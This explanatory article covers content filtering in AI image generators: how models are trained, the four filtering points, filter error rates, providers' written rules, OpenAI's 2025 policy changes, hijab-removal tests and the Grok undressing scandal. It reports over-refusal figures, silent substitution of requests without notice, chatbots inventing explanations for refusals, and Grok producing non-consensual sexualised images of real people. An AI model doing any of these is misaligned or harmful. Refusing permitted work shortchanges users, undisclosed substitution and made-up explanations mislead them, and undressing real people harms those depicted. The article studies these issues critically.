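# Content filtering in AI image generators: what is blocked, who decides, and what can no longer be pictured

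## How image generators work and where content can be filtered

An AI image generator is a product that turns a written description into a picture. Its core is a text-to-image model, a neural network trained on captioned pictures. The provider adds a text box, a set of rules and software that enforces them. The prompt is the description that the user types, sometimes with a picture attached. Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and the image tool in ChatGPT are online generators. Stable Diffusion, from the company Stability AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its files and run them without the provider's filters. Text-to-image models began to approach the quality of photographs in 2022. By 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counted more than 3 billion pictures a week from its own tools, according to The Next Web.

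Providers use content filtering to limit what their image generators draw. The term covers any step, from assembling the training data to inspecting the finished picture, that stops a model from learning or drawing some content, or a user from requesting or receiving it. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) lists disinformation and sexual pictures of people who never consented among the malicious uses of generators, and child sexual abuse material among the illegal content that filters target. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* warns that, without safeguards, more realistic output could lead to more convincing deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures of real people and events. Critics of the filters mostly accept these aims. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and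 Oliver, 2024), an audit of five models, supports the goal of preventing misuse but objects to much of what the filters blocked, to the criteria used and to who sets them.

### Learning from captioned pictures

If a user types "a mother breastfeeding her baby on a park bench", the images the generator can produce depend first on the pictures it was trained on, perhaps years earlier.

Developers need pictures paired with text to train an image generator. *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes how collections of these pairs grew. Researchers picked the pictures for the early ones by hand and often had people write the descriptions. LAION-5B, a public collection from 2022, holds about 5.85 billion pairs that software gathered from the web. Its text, like that of other web-scale collections, comes mostly from alt-text, the short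 description in a web page's code for readers who cannot see the picture. Automatic filters then discard a pair if, for instance, the picture is too small, the text does not match it or, in some collections, the pair is labelled NSFW. NSFW ("not safe for work") is an industry term for sexual, nude or gory content and has no agreed boundary.

Training is a long series of small corrections. The model produces a result from a caption, and software measures how far that result is from the picture that came with the caption. The software then adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to narrow the gap. The model learns what breastfeeding looks like from these examples, not from a programmed definition. If the collection holds many captioned photographs of nursing mothers, the weights come to encode how the baby lies and where the mother's arm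 goes. If it holds hardly any, the model may still assemble something from mothers, babies and benches, but it will probably get the nursing wrong.

### CLIP and the similarity score

Many text-to-image models rely on a second network, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, to connect words with pictures. CLIP places pictures and texts in one numerical space, so that software can score how close they are in meaning. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for 500,000 words and phrases and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

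CLIP has one part that converts a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. The team fed in 32,768 pairs at a time. For each batch, the training procedure raised the similarity between every picture and its own caption and lowered it for all the wrong combinations, of which a batch that size contains more than a billion. The measure is cosine similarity. With c for the caption's list of numbers and v for the picture's, it is

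cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (|c| × |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative value and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so a similarity of 0.3 is a good match. To make the scores easier to read, they proposed rescaling them with the formula 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), which turns 0.3 into 0.75.

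Hessel and colleagues tested how reliable such scores are on 32,000 pictures, each with a correct caption and a copy in which one noun was wrong ("bicycle" for "motorcycle", say). The correct caption got the higher score 87.2% of the time. On news captions, which require knowledge of the context, CLIP did worse than older methods that compare a caption with human-written ones. Both results matter for filtering, because anyone who can describe a forbidden subject can score pictures against that description. A photograph of a nursing mother may well score high against both "a mother feeding her baby" and "a topless woman", and the scores alone do not show which description is apt.

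### Drawing by removing noise

Most image generators of the early 2020s use diffusion. In training, software adds random noise to a picture, from a little to so much that nothing recognisable remains, and the model predicts the noise from the noisy version. If ε is the noise that the software added and ε̂ is the model's prediction, training minimises the average of |ε − ε̂|². To generate a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a portion of what it predicts to be noise, over anything from a few dozen steps to a thousand.

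Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computing power diffusion needs enough to make it practical for wide use, and their design became the basis of Stable Diffusion. They first trained a separate network to compress pictures and restore them. When each side is compressed by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. All the noise removal happens on this smaller grid, which the network then turns back into pixels in a single pass.

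The prompt enters through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder (CLIP's, in the first versions of Stable Diffusion) turns the prompt into a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. At every step, the model scores each patch of the unfinished picture against each list, converts the scores into weights, and mixes in information from the words in proportion to those weights. "Baby" gets a large weight in some patches and "bench" in others. Because the text acts at every step, a developer can change how the picture develops partway through without changing the user's prompt.

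Chat assistants used to pass the user's request to a separate drawing model of this kind. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, then its main chat model, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the ability as sitting "deep in the architecture". Until then, as the survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) recounts, models that interpret pictures and models that draw them had developed along separate lines. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes three ways of joining them:

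- One network cuts a picture into units called tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. OpenAI's GPT Image models are of this autoregressive type.
- One network handles both text and picture, but produces the picture by diffusion.
- A language model interprets the prompt and hands its internal representation to a separate diffusion model.

For filtering, the merger means that a system able to discuss a request can also decline it or quietly reinterpret it before drawing anything.

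### The four filtering points

Hao and colleagues at Google Research sorted the moderation of generators into three types: changes to the training data, controls inside the model, and filters on what goes in and what comes out. Filters on words and filters on pictures make different mistakes, so it is useful to count them separately, which gives four points where content can be filtered. *Moderator* (2024) lists methods in use at all four. The Google team observed that changing the data or the model may require new data, expensive sorting or retraining, while a provider can add or adjust a filter on prompts or finished pictures almost at once.

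A classifier meant to remove pornography from the training data can also discard photographs of nursing mothers, leaving the model with few or none to learn from. Data filtering reduces harmful output but does not eliminate it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed every training picture their classifier had flagged and still judged 16.6% of the images the model generated unsafe, nearly all of them from prompts designed to provoke unsafe output.

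A word list, a classifier or a language model can block a prompt before image generation starts. Of the five models that Riccio and colleagues audited, all but Midjourney blocked "a breastfeeding baby" at this stage. The provider can also rewrite the prompt automatically, so "a mother breastfeeding her baby" might reach the image model as "a fully clothed mother holding her baby".

While an image is being generated, the provider can use a built-in negative prompt, which is text that the process steers away from at each step. The provider can also alter the model's trained weights so that it no longer draws a chosen subject or style, a technique called concept erasure. Erasing nudity may unintentionally affect pictures of breastfeeding, so that a request for a nursing mother produces a feeding bottle or a baby asleep against a buttoned coat.

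The last point where content can be filtered is the finished picture, which an output filter inspects and withholds if it appears to break the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of such filters, includes a written rule that blocks exposed female nipples, with exemptions for medical or health-education material and for nudity that is part of a cultural custom or a sport. Whether the picture of the mother on the bench gets through would depend on whether the angle exposes a nipple, and then on whether the filter classes the picture as health education or as an ordinary family scene. Large products filter at several points. ChatGPT's image generator, for example, combines data filtering with checks on the prompt and the result.

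### Three kinds of loss

A generator's representational range is the set of people, subjects, moods and styles that a user can in practice get it to depict. A subject that the weights encode well is still outside the range if every request for it fails. The range can shrink in three ways.

An image generator may fail to picture a subject because the model never learned it. Rewording the prompt won't help much then, and the remedy is more training on suitable pictures. If the model has learned the subject but a filter blocks it, the failure is the easiest kind to reverse, because the provider only has to change a rule or a threshold. Filtering is often visible but less often explained. Besides plain refusals, Riccio and colleagues encountered black screens, blurred pictures and batches with fewer than the usual four images.

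Silent substitution, in which the generator accepts a request but draws something else, is harder to detect. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a deliberate form of it. OpenAI trained the product's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, to transform adversarial requests into safe ones. On prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures, 6.7% of the results in this mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. Substitution is a good outcome when the request is for a fake nude. If the same behaviour were applied to the breastfeeding request, the user would get a mother with a bottle and no notice of the change, and might reasonably conclude that the model cannot draw breastfeeding. OpenAI's figures cover only adversarial prompts, so they don't show how often harmless requests are changed in this way.

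An outsider can switch off an open-weight model's output filter and see whether the missing picture appears, but has to guess from refusals and results when the product is closed.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can err in two directions. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and a false negative is a forbidden item that it misses. Suppose an output filter inspects 1,000 pictures, of which 20 really break the rules:

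| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter withholds | 18 | 42 (false positives) | 60 |
| Filter lets through | 2 (false negatives) | 938 | 940 |

Recall is the share of forbidden pictures that the filter catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of withheld pictures that are actually forbidden, here 18 of 60, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures that the filter withholds, here 42 of 980, or about 4.3%, and the nursing mother would be one of those 42. So a filter can catch 90% of forbidden pictures, leave more than 95% of harmless ones alone, and still be wrong about seven of every ten pictures it withholds, because harmless pictures are so much more common.

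Providers tend to publish recall, the share of violating pictures that their filters catch. In OpenAI's April 2026 test, the combined checks caught 658 of 685 violating pictures (96.1%), but the company did not say what share of harmless pictures they withheld. At 3 billion pictures a week, a false positive rate of even 1% would mean withholding tens of millions of harmless pictures each week.

The balance between the two errors depends on a threshold. A classifier usually gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the provider decides at what score to block. A lower threshold raises recall and also produces more false positives. Hao and colleagues worked through such a choice with 40,904 pictures that a diffusion model had made from 10,226 prompts, about half of them adversarial. Their main measure of safety is the safe rate:

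safe rate = 1 − (harmful pictures / all pictures generated)

A generator that returned only blank squares would score perfectly on this measure alone. As an illustration, Hao and colleagues set the threshold for sexual content to block the top 5% of scores. The cut-off was about 0.09, so the classifier's estimate of the chance that a picture at the threshold was explicit was roughly one in eleven. The team said the scores were probably low because they had already removed the explicit pictures that software could find from the training data. If the scores were roughly accurate, most pictures just above the threshold were harmless. The team did not count these, and they stressed that the right threshold depends on the use and the audience.

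They did ask whom the filter hits, and this is the more original part of the framework. It sets four tests of fairness beside the safe rate:

- Diversity of representation asks who appears when the prompt names no group. The measure is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the pictures; it rises as the shares even out.
- Equal treatment asks whether some groups disappear from the results more often than others.
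- Stereotype amplification asks how strongly a group goes together with some feature in the pictures. Prompts for faces from Arab countries, for example, produced head coverings far more often than prompts for faces from elsewhere.
- Counterfactual fairness asks whether "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" fare alike.

The team also defined but did not test metric equity, which means that the product as a whole works equally well for everyone. For example, it would complete requests for non-Western clothing as reliably as requests for Western clothing.

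When the prompt did not specify gender, the sexual-content filter would have blocked 4.8% of the pictures that showed only feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of those that showed only masculine-presenting people. When it did, the rates were nearly equal (3.6% and 3.7%), and in closely matched pairs of prompts the gap reversed (1.2% and 2.4%). These figures come from one model and one filter, with gender labels assigned by software, so they show only that a rule that mentions no group can still block pictures of one group more often than another, and that which group is blocked more may change with the wording of the prompt. Hao and colleagues recommend that developers block what exceeds the threshold while keeping the difference between groups as small as possible.

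Better classifiers would reduce this unevenness only where it comes from classification errors. The rule in *PolicyShiftGuard* covers female nipples but not male ones, so a filter that applied it perfectly would still block a picture of a bare-chested woman and allow the equivalent picture of a man.

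## What the written rules forbid and who writes them

Someone decides on rules such as the one on female nipples. Image providers publish their rules in usage policies, community guidelines and terms of service. A product may block more or less than its published rules suggest, but most users have no other account of what a generator is supposed to refuse.

### Five lists from 2024

In mid-2024 Riccio and colleagues compared the rules of five providers and noted which kinds of content each one explicitly named as forbidden:

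| Named as forbidden | Stability AI | OpenAI | Midjourney | Microsoft | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and hate, explicit nudity, violence, "shocking" content | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Illegal activity, deception | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Self-harm | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Risks for minors, privacy violations | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Non-explicit nudity | – | yes | yes | – | – |
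| Defamation | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Terrorism and extremism | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Politics, health, spam | – | yes | – | – | – |

A dash means only that the provider's page did not name the category. OpenAI's list had no entry for risks to minors, but this does not mean that the company allowed sexual pictures of children. The types of document also differed. OpenAI's was a help page for DALL·E 2, an older image model, while Stability AI's was the terms of service for its bot on the chat platform Discord. Some of the differences between providers are probably due to who wrote the page and for which product.

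The agreement in the top row is also weaker than it looks. Riccio and colleagues point out that what counts as "shocking" varies with culture and personal experience, and that "deception" has no clear threshold. A user who wants a picture of a birth or a surgical wound cannot tell from the word "shocking" whether the rule forbids it.

### From forbidden subjects to forbidden uses

OpenAI's 2024 list no longer applies. The company merged its rules into one set for all products in October 2025, and the current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026. It mostly forbids certain uses of a picture and names few subjects. A ban on promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating has replaced the "Health" category, and "Politics" now covers only campaigning, lobbying and election interference. The page does not mention shocking content. It has no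 general ban on nudity, only bans on sexual violence, on intimate content without consent, and on sexualising minors or showing them sexual material. Under this wording, a medical leaflet could include a portrait of a person with anorexia, but not a picture that encourages starvation.

Rules about political pictures have spread beyond OpenAI. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a Midjourney rule against generating images for political campaigns.

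OpenAI's usage policies don't list everything its image generator refuses, and the limits specific to pictures are in other documents. In its March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI committed to preventing erotic imagery in general and added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. Neither rule appears in the usage policies. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, an OpenAI page from July 2025, forbade users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. The 2026 policy has a narrower rule, which bans using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". It also allows OpenAI to exempt chosen partners from some rules case by case.

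### What users can find out

AI companies typically scatter their content rules across several documents. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of 14 generative tools in late 2024, 12 of which make pictures. All 14 are based in the United States. The team saved 51 pages and found moderation rules on 44 of them, including terms of service, acceptable use policies and help centres. Only CivitAI, a site where users share image models, kept all its rules on forbidden content in one dedicated place.

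All 14 tools forbid users from getting around the restrictions. Thirteen have explicit rules about output and ten about prompts. Twelve also regulate what users do with the images, though the companies can hardly enforce this. Gao and colleagues sorted the forbidden content into four groups: content that harms people or public safety, content that violates someone's rights, misleading content, and sexual or violent content that is not suitable for everyone. The rules of every tool except NovelAI covered all four.

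Social networks often let users decide, with personal filters, how much sexual or violent material they see, whereas the providers of many generators ban it for everybody. Riccio and colleagues accept that making new pictures may call for more caution than finding existing ones, but they noticed the same contrast with Google's image search, which returned thousands of results for every prompt in their audit and lets users turn off its SafeSearch filter.

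The policies contain little about how violations are detected. Those for seven of the 14 tools mention automated detection and those for five mention human reviewers, mostly without detail. Adobe's guidelines for Firefly refer at one point only to "available technologies, vendors, or processes". Twelve tools' policies make users responsible for their inputs and the outputs, and 13 include disclaimers about the outputs.

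The providers of ten tools say they block offending prompts, or remove or blur offending pictures. Five specify account penalties for forbidden content in particular, and three warn users first. Gao and colleagues found no difference in how the tools handle different kinds of violation, apart from certain illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, which OpenAI reports to a national clearing house. Only five providers clearly explain how to appeal, and most of those appeals concern suspended accounts, not blocked pictures. Stability AI advised users of its web tool, DreamStudio, to try a different prompt if they were unhappy with a blurred picture. OpenAI's 2026 policy, however, invites users to appeal mistaken enforcement.

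To learn how users experience all this, the team searched Reddit forums about six of the tools, kept 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random 130 of them, along with 3,839 comments. Some users were glad of the filters. One was relieved that ChatGPT would not make deepfakes that could pass for evidence of adultery. Many more of the themes were complaints, some of them about what happens after a refusal. Users got a generic notice that did not specify which rule they had broken. Some were afraid to experiment because they believed they would lose their accounts after a hidden number of blocked prompts. One user waited five months to get an account back.

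The search terms included "censor", "ban" and "restrict", so the sample was bound to contain many complaints and cannot show how common any of them is. It is better evidence of what users do not know. When one user asked ChatGPT why it had withheld one of four pencil sketches of foxes, the chatbot replied that it did not know. Other users received explanations that made no sense. A chatbot may make up its explanation for a refusal from the prompt, since the filter that blocked the image can be a separate system.

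### How a company drafts and tests a rule

Some of the people behind these rules learned the work at social networks. In the podcast episode *Moderating Is Such Sweet Sorrow*, Dave Willner recalls joining Facebook as its twelfth content moderator, when it had no written rules, and drafting many of the first ones. After six years at Airbnb, Willner was at OpenAI for the launches of DALL·E and ChatGPT. This background may help explain why generators' policies so closely resemble those of social networks in layout and content, as Gao and colleagues found.

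Ziad Reslan, a member of OpenAI's product policy team, more recently described the company's process to a Harvard class on AI safety, in a talk that Yang and Crosier Samuel summarise in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 5 Content Policies*. People write the policy, software screens for violations, and human moderators handle the difficult cases that the software or users flag. The drafters weigh legal risk and the potential for imminent harm, among other things. Reslan wanted the group to include people from a wide range of backgrounds.

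Reslan argued that it is harder to write rules for pictures than for text, because a picture comes without reasons. A chatbot asked for the best fruit can discuss several, but an image generator that returns a picture of a banana presents the banana as the best. The prompt can also change what a picture means. A picture of Donald Trump in front of an American flag is unremarkable if the user asked for exactly that, but it is a political statement if the user asked who the best US president was. An output filter that checks only the finished picture would have to treat both cases the same way.

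The students then voted on pictures such as a Renaissance-style beheading, Taylor Swift hugging Kermit the Frog and a plane hitting the Eiffel Tower, and tried to write rules that matched their votes. Every set of rules had loopholes. "Wherever you draw the line you create edge cases," Reslan told them. People can also disagree about how to apply a rule once it is written. Earlier in the class, the students had split almost evenly over whether an existing Facebook rule required removing a post that quoted Joseph Goebbels.

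To check whether the GPT-4o image generator followed its rules, OpenAI hired outside testers, known as red teamers, to try to get forbidden pictures out of the system. It turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, generated thousands more by machine, and added prompts that reflected real-world use. It scored the system on whether it avoided producing forbidden pictures and whether it avoided over-refusal, meaning the refusal of requests that OpenAI's rules allow. A perfect score is 1. In each cell below, the first figure is the score with only the filters on prompts and finished pictures, and the second is the score when the chat model could also refuse.

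| Test prompts | Avoiding forbidden pictures | Avoiding over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| From red teamers | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Written by machine | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Reflecting real-world use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

On the red teamers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse improved safety by 1.6 points and worsened over-refusal by 8.5, a trade-off OpenAI evidently thought worthwhile. On the prompts meant to resemble real use, both effects were far smaller. OpenAI deserves credit for measuring both here, which it does not do in its 2026 system cards. But the over-refusal score uses the company's own rules to define what is harmless, so it can reveal when a filter blocks more than the rules forbid, but not when the rules themselves forbid too much.

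Companies also revise their rules often. OpenAI's usage policy changelog has 14 entries between February 2021 and October 2026. In its April 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that it had retrained its safety classifier in response to feedback. It had also stopped evaluating pictures mainly by whether they matched a listed category, and now looks more at whether they could do real harm.

### OpenAI's change of course in March 2025

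The largest revision with a published explanation came with GPT-4o's image generator. OpenAI had previously tried to block all pictures of public figures. With DALL·E 3, released in 2023, ChatGPT removed public figures' names when it rewrote users' prompts, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*. From March 2025 users could depict adult public figures, under the same rules on violence, hate and erotic content as for anyone else, and public figures who objected could opt out. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-4o system card says the change was meant to allow educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

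Other rules in the addendum also depended on context. Users could depict violence in artistic or fictional settings, though not always in photorealistic and graphic form, and could generate hateful symbols for critical, educational or neutral purposes.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the reasoning that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Jang argued that staff at AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, that they tend to fixate on worst cases and undervalue small everyday benefits such as a good joke, and that they rarely consider the value of what never gets made because somebody feared the worst.

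Jang's most telling example of "offensive" content is that the model used to refuse requests such as making a person in a picture heavier or making their eyes look more Asian. The refusals were presumably meant to prevent insults, but they implied that being heavy or looking Asian was itself offensive. Jang asks whether the staff's discomfort came from a risk of harm or only from their own opinions, which seems a good test for any rule of this kind.

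The post explains OpenAI's reasoning but contains no data on harm before or after the change, so it doesn't show that the reasoning was right. Commercial pressure may also have played a part. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that competitors such as xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, restricted images less. Jang also does not discuss a drawback of the opt-out. The blanket ban protected public figures automatically, but they now have to know about the opt-out and apply for it, perhaps after the first damaging picture has already circulated.

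OpenAI loosened some rules, but Jang wrote that it chose stronger protection wherever a decision involved minors. According to the addendum, users could not edit uploaded photographs of children at launch. To enforce this, OpenAI used a classifier to recognise children and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In testing, it caught 97% of the photorealistic children, but about one in five of the pictures it labelled that way showed something else. Some young-looking adults will therefore have been unable to edit their own portraits. OpenAI decided who would bear that burden, though many people would accept it given what the rule is meant to prevent.

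### Religious satire and the hijab

Satire was one of OpenAI's reasons for allowing pictures of public figures in 2025. In September 2026, a footnote in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 listed "religious figures, religious satire" among the less common categories "that should be protected against". It also listed fabricated or compromising depictions of real people and attempts to get around the safeguards.

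The footnote may describe what the testers tried rather than a set of bans. Its list ends with "image-based requests", which OpenAI obviously does not forbid, since editing pictures is one of the product's main features. OpenAI reports results only for the group as a whole, so they do not show how the generator treats a cartoon of a prophet or a pope. Still, the wording presents religious satire as something to guard against. The public usage policies mention neither religion nor satire, so if there is a rule, users cannot read it. A rule against mocking religion would also be a substantial value judgement. It would protect believers from insult, but it would take a very old form of criticism away from everybody else, including people who want to criticise their own religion.

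In *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, Young (2026) reports that the newspaper asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, but both declined to remove a woman's dress, although Grok offered to change the dress to underwear. Google's Gemini refused to remove the hijab at first, citing consent, but showed the woman with her hair uncovered when asked to make her look more "western". Anthropic's Claude, which cannot edit images, replied that it would not make this edit in any case.

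ChatGPT explained that a hijab is a head covering, while taking off a dress would expose the body. When the reporter pressed the point, it replied that uncovering someone's hair can nonetheless violate her privacy or religious practice. Such explanations are poor evidence of how a filter works, as the Reddit users discovered, and OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment. But this one fits the published rules. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), a commentary on the test, argues that companies borrow their categories from laws and platform rules against non-consensual intimate images, so the restrictions depend on whether an edit exposes skin. In January 2026, after a scandal over Grok undressing women in photographs, X announced measures to stop its Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", wording that does not cover removing a headscarf.

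The test was small, and the woman in the picture did not exist, so rules about the consent of real people may not have applied. ChatGPT and Gemini also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit, though Gemini removed the turban only after some rewording of the request, so it would be wrong to conclude that the companies set out to exempt Muslim women in particular. The rules don't seem to cover religious dress of any kind.

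Muslim women nevertheless risk more from this than most people. The Guardian ran its test after a far-right member of the French parliament posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. In India, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate analysed 1,326 posts with AI-generated images and found that sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most engagement, 6.7 million interactions. Eviane Leidig, the centre's research director, told the Guardian that removing a veil may not clearly break platform rules "but it's still harmful".

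Image tools can also remove a hijab without being asked. In a letter to Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a Berkeley researcher reported that 22 of 25 paid image and headshot tools replaced the hijab in uploaded photographs with invented hair. The cause may well be the training data rather than a content rule, but a company that considered religious dress worth protecting would presumably have tested for this.

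### Whether the rules export American norms

Riccio and colleagues argue that wherever people use an image generator, its moderation carries the values of the society that built it. They call this a new form of cultural colonisation. They describe all the providers they studied as American, and suggest that Puritanism, with its emphasis on sexual modesty and social conformity, may still influence what these companies consider unsafe.

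The best evidence for this is the different treatment of sex and violence. In their audit, every model except Midjourney blocked a portrait of a pole dancer, whose work is legal, and none blocked a mafia boss. OpenAI's 2025 addendum likewise makes an allowance for violence in artistic and fictional work but lists none for erotic images. The hijab test partly fits too, because a rule that protects the torso but not the hair follows one idea of modesty and ignores others that hundreds of millions of people live by.

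That does not show that the rules are Puritan, or even distinctively American. None of the generators in the audit was treated as foreign, and Gao and colleagues deliberately excluded non-US companies from their study, so neither study shows whether providers elsewhere write different rules. Stability AI began in London, and its Stable Diffusion 3 was the strictest of the five models on physical appearance. If a shared national culture were the main cause, the American companies would probably also have behaved alike, but Midjourney blocked the fewest prompts and Microsoft's Bing, running DALL·E 3, blocked the most.

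Some of the prudishness may be crude engineering. All five models rejected any prompt containing the word "nude", even one for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. But the Stability AI and Midjourney models produced some nudity when asked for new versions of Botticelli or Michelangelo without the word, which suggests a list of banned words more than a moral doctrine. Laws, payment companies and governments, not all of them American, also influence the rules. Indonesia and Malaysia, for example, both blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes. If OpenAI does guard against religious satire, American norms would be an odd source for that rule, since the US constitution protects mockery of religion.

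There is good evidence for the narrower claim that a few companies apply one set of judgements to users in very different cultures. The claim about Puritanism is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to compare providers from several countries on the same date and ask users in those countries where they would draw the lines.

Riccio and colleagues themselves answer much of the charge of cultural imposition. They trace the bans on violence, harassment, hate, self-harm, terrorism, defamation, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and risks to minors to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. Several of these bans correspond directly to rights in the Declaration. Article 12 protects privacy and reputation, so a ban on fake nudes of real people can be justified without Puritan values. Article 25 entitles children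 to special protection, and article 27 protects authors' interests in their work.

That list of rights-based categories does not include nudity as such, "shocking" content, politics or health, where most of the disputed refusals occur. Article 19 of the Declaration also protects freedom of expression. Article 29 permits limits on rights to meet "the just requirements of morality", but only if they are set by law in a democratic society. A company's usage policy is not a law, and it binds users in other countries who had no vote on it.

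## Laws, lawsuits, payment companies and governments behind the rules

Providers write their own usage policies, but courts, regulators, payment companies and governments can penalize them for some pictures. One explanation of the filters is that providers block whatever could get them sued, fined, cut off or embarrassed, and make less effort to prevent harm that falls only on other people.

A small calculation shows what the view predicts. Suppose a filter estimates the chance that a picture breaks the rules at p. Let L be the average cost to the provider of delivering a forbidden picture, and b its gain from delivering a harmless one. A provider that counts only its own costs and gains will withhold the picture when

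p × L > (1 − p) × b, or equivalently p > b / (b + L)

If a provider gains 5 cents (b) from delivering a harmless picture and loses $5 (L) from delivering one that breaks the rules, it withholds anything with more than about a 1% chance of breaking them. If a new law raises L to $50, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the filter blocks many more harmless pictures. Strictness should therefore rise with legal and reputational exposure. A provider that cared about victims would also count their suffering in L. Concern for victims and fear of exposure both favour blocking a sexual picture of a child, so the two motives can be distinguished only in cases where the harm to the victim and the provider's exposure differ.

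### Fake nudes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. It covers AI-made pictures, which it calls digital forgeries, if a reasonable person could not tell them from authentic ones. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the forgery depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the forgery is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act makes exceptions for medical, scientific and educational purposes, among others, and leaves child sexual abuse material to older criminal law.

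Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements and applies them to social media, messaging apps and image-sharing sites. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation.

The Act does not require image generators to filter anything, because it punishes publishing a picture, not making one. Its definition of "intimate" comes from a 2022 law and covers exposed genitals, female nipples and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini falls outside it. The Act also gives platforms a reason to err towards removal, because they are immune from claims if they take down a lawful picture in good faith but risk a fine if they leave up an unlawful one.

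### Grok and the undressing of real people

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and the chatbot Grok publicly posted the edited images. Grok's developer, Elon Musk's xAI, had made light moderation a selling point. Mexico Business News' *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown* traces the product's "spicy mode", which had fewer restrictions on adult content, to Musk's opposition to what he calls "woke" orthodoxy. According to Nolan (2026), researchers found that Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, including some of children.

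xAI changed the product in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to trace but did not restrict what they could ask for. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for anyone, subscribers included, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. A second measure concerned generating such images of real people. DW quotes the company as blocking these only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A day later The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block did not yet work.

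By then several governments had acted. Besides the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, California's attorney general had opened an investigation, according to LexisNexis. Ofcom, the British media regulator, was investigating X and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. In September Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of intimate deepfakes, and in October it was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation (Ofcom, 2026).

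This is the strongest recent argument for stricter filtering. The people in the photographs had not chosen to use the product and gained nothing from it. A 48-hour removal rule would have been too slow to protect them, since a reply on X can reach a large audience within minutes, and much of what Grok posted was not explicit enough for the federal Act anyway. A filter on the request would have prevented the harm. The episode also closely fits the interest explanation. The harm was obvious from the first day, but xAI acted when its own exposure rose, and it expressly limited one of its two blocks to places where the pictures were illegal, though the other went beyond what US federal law required.

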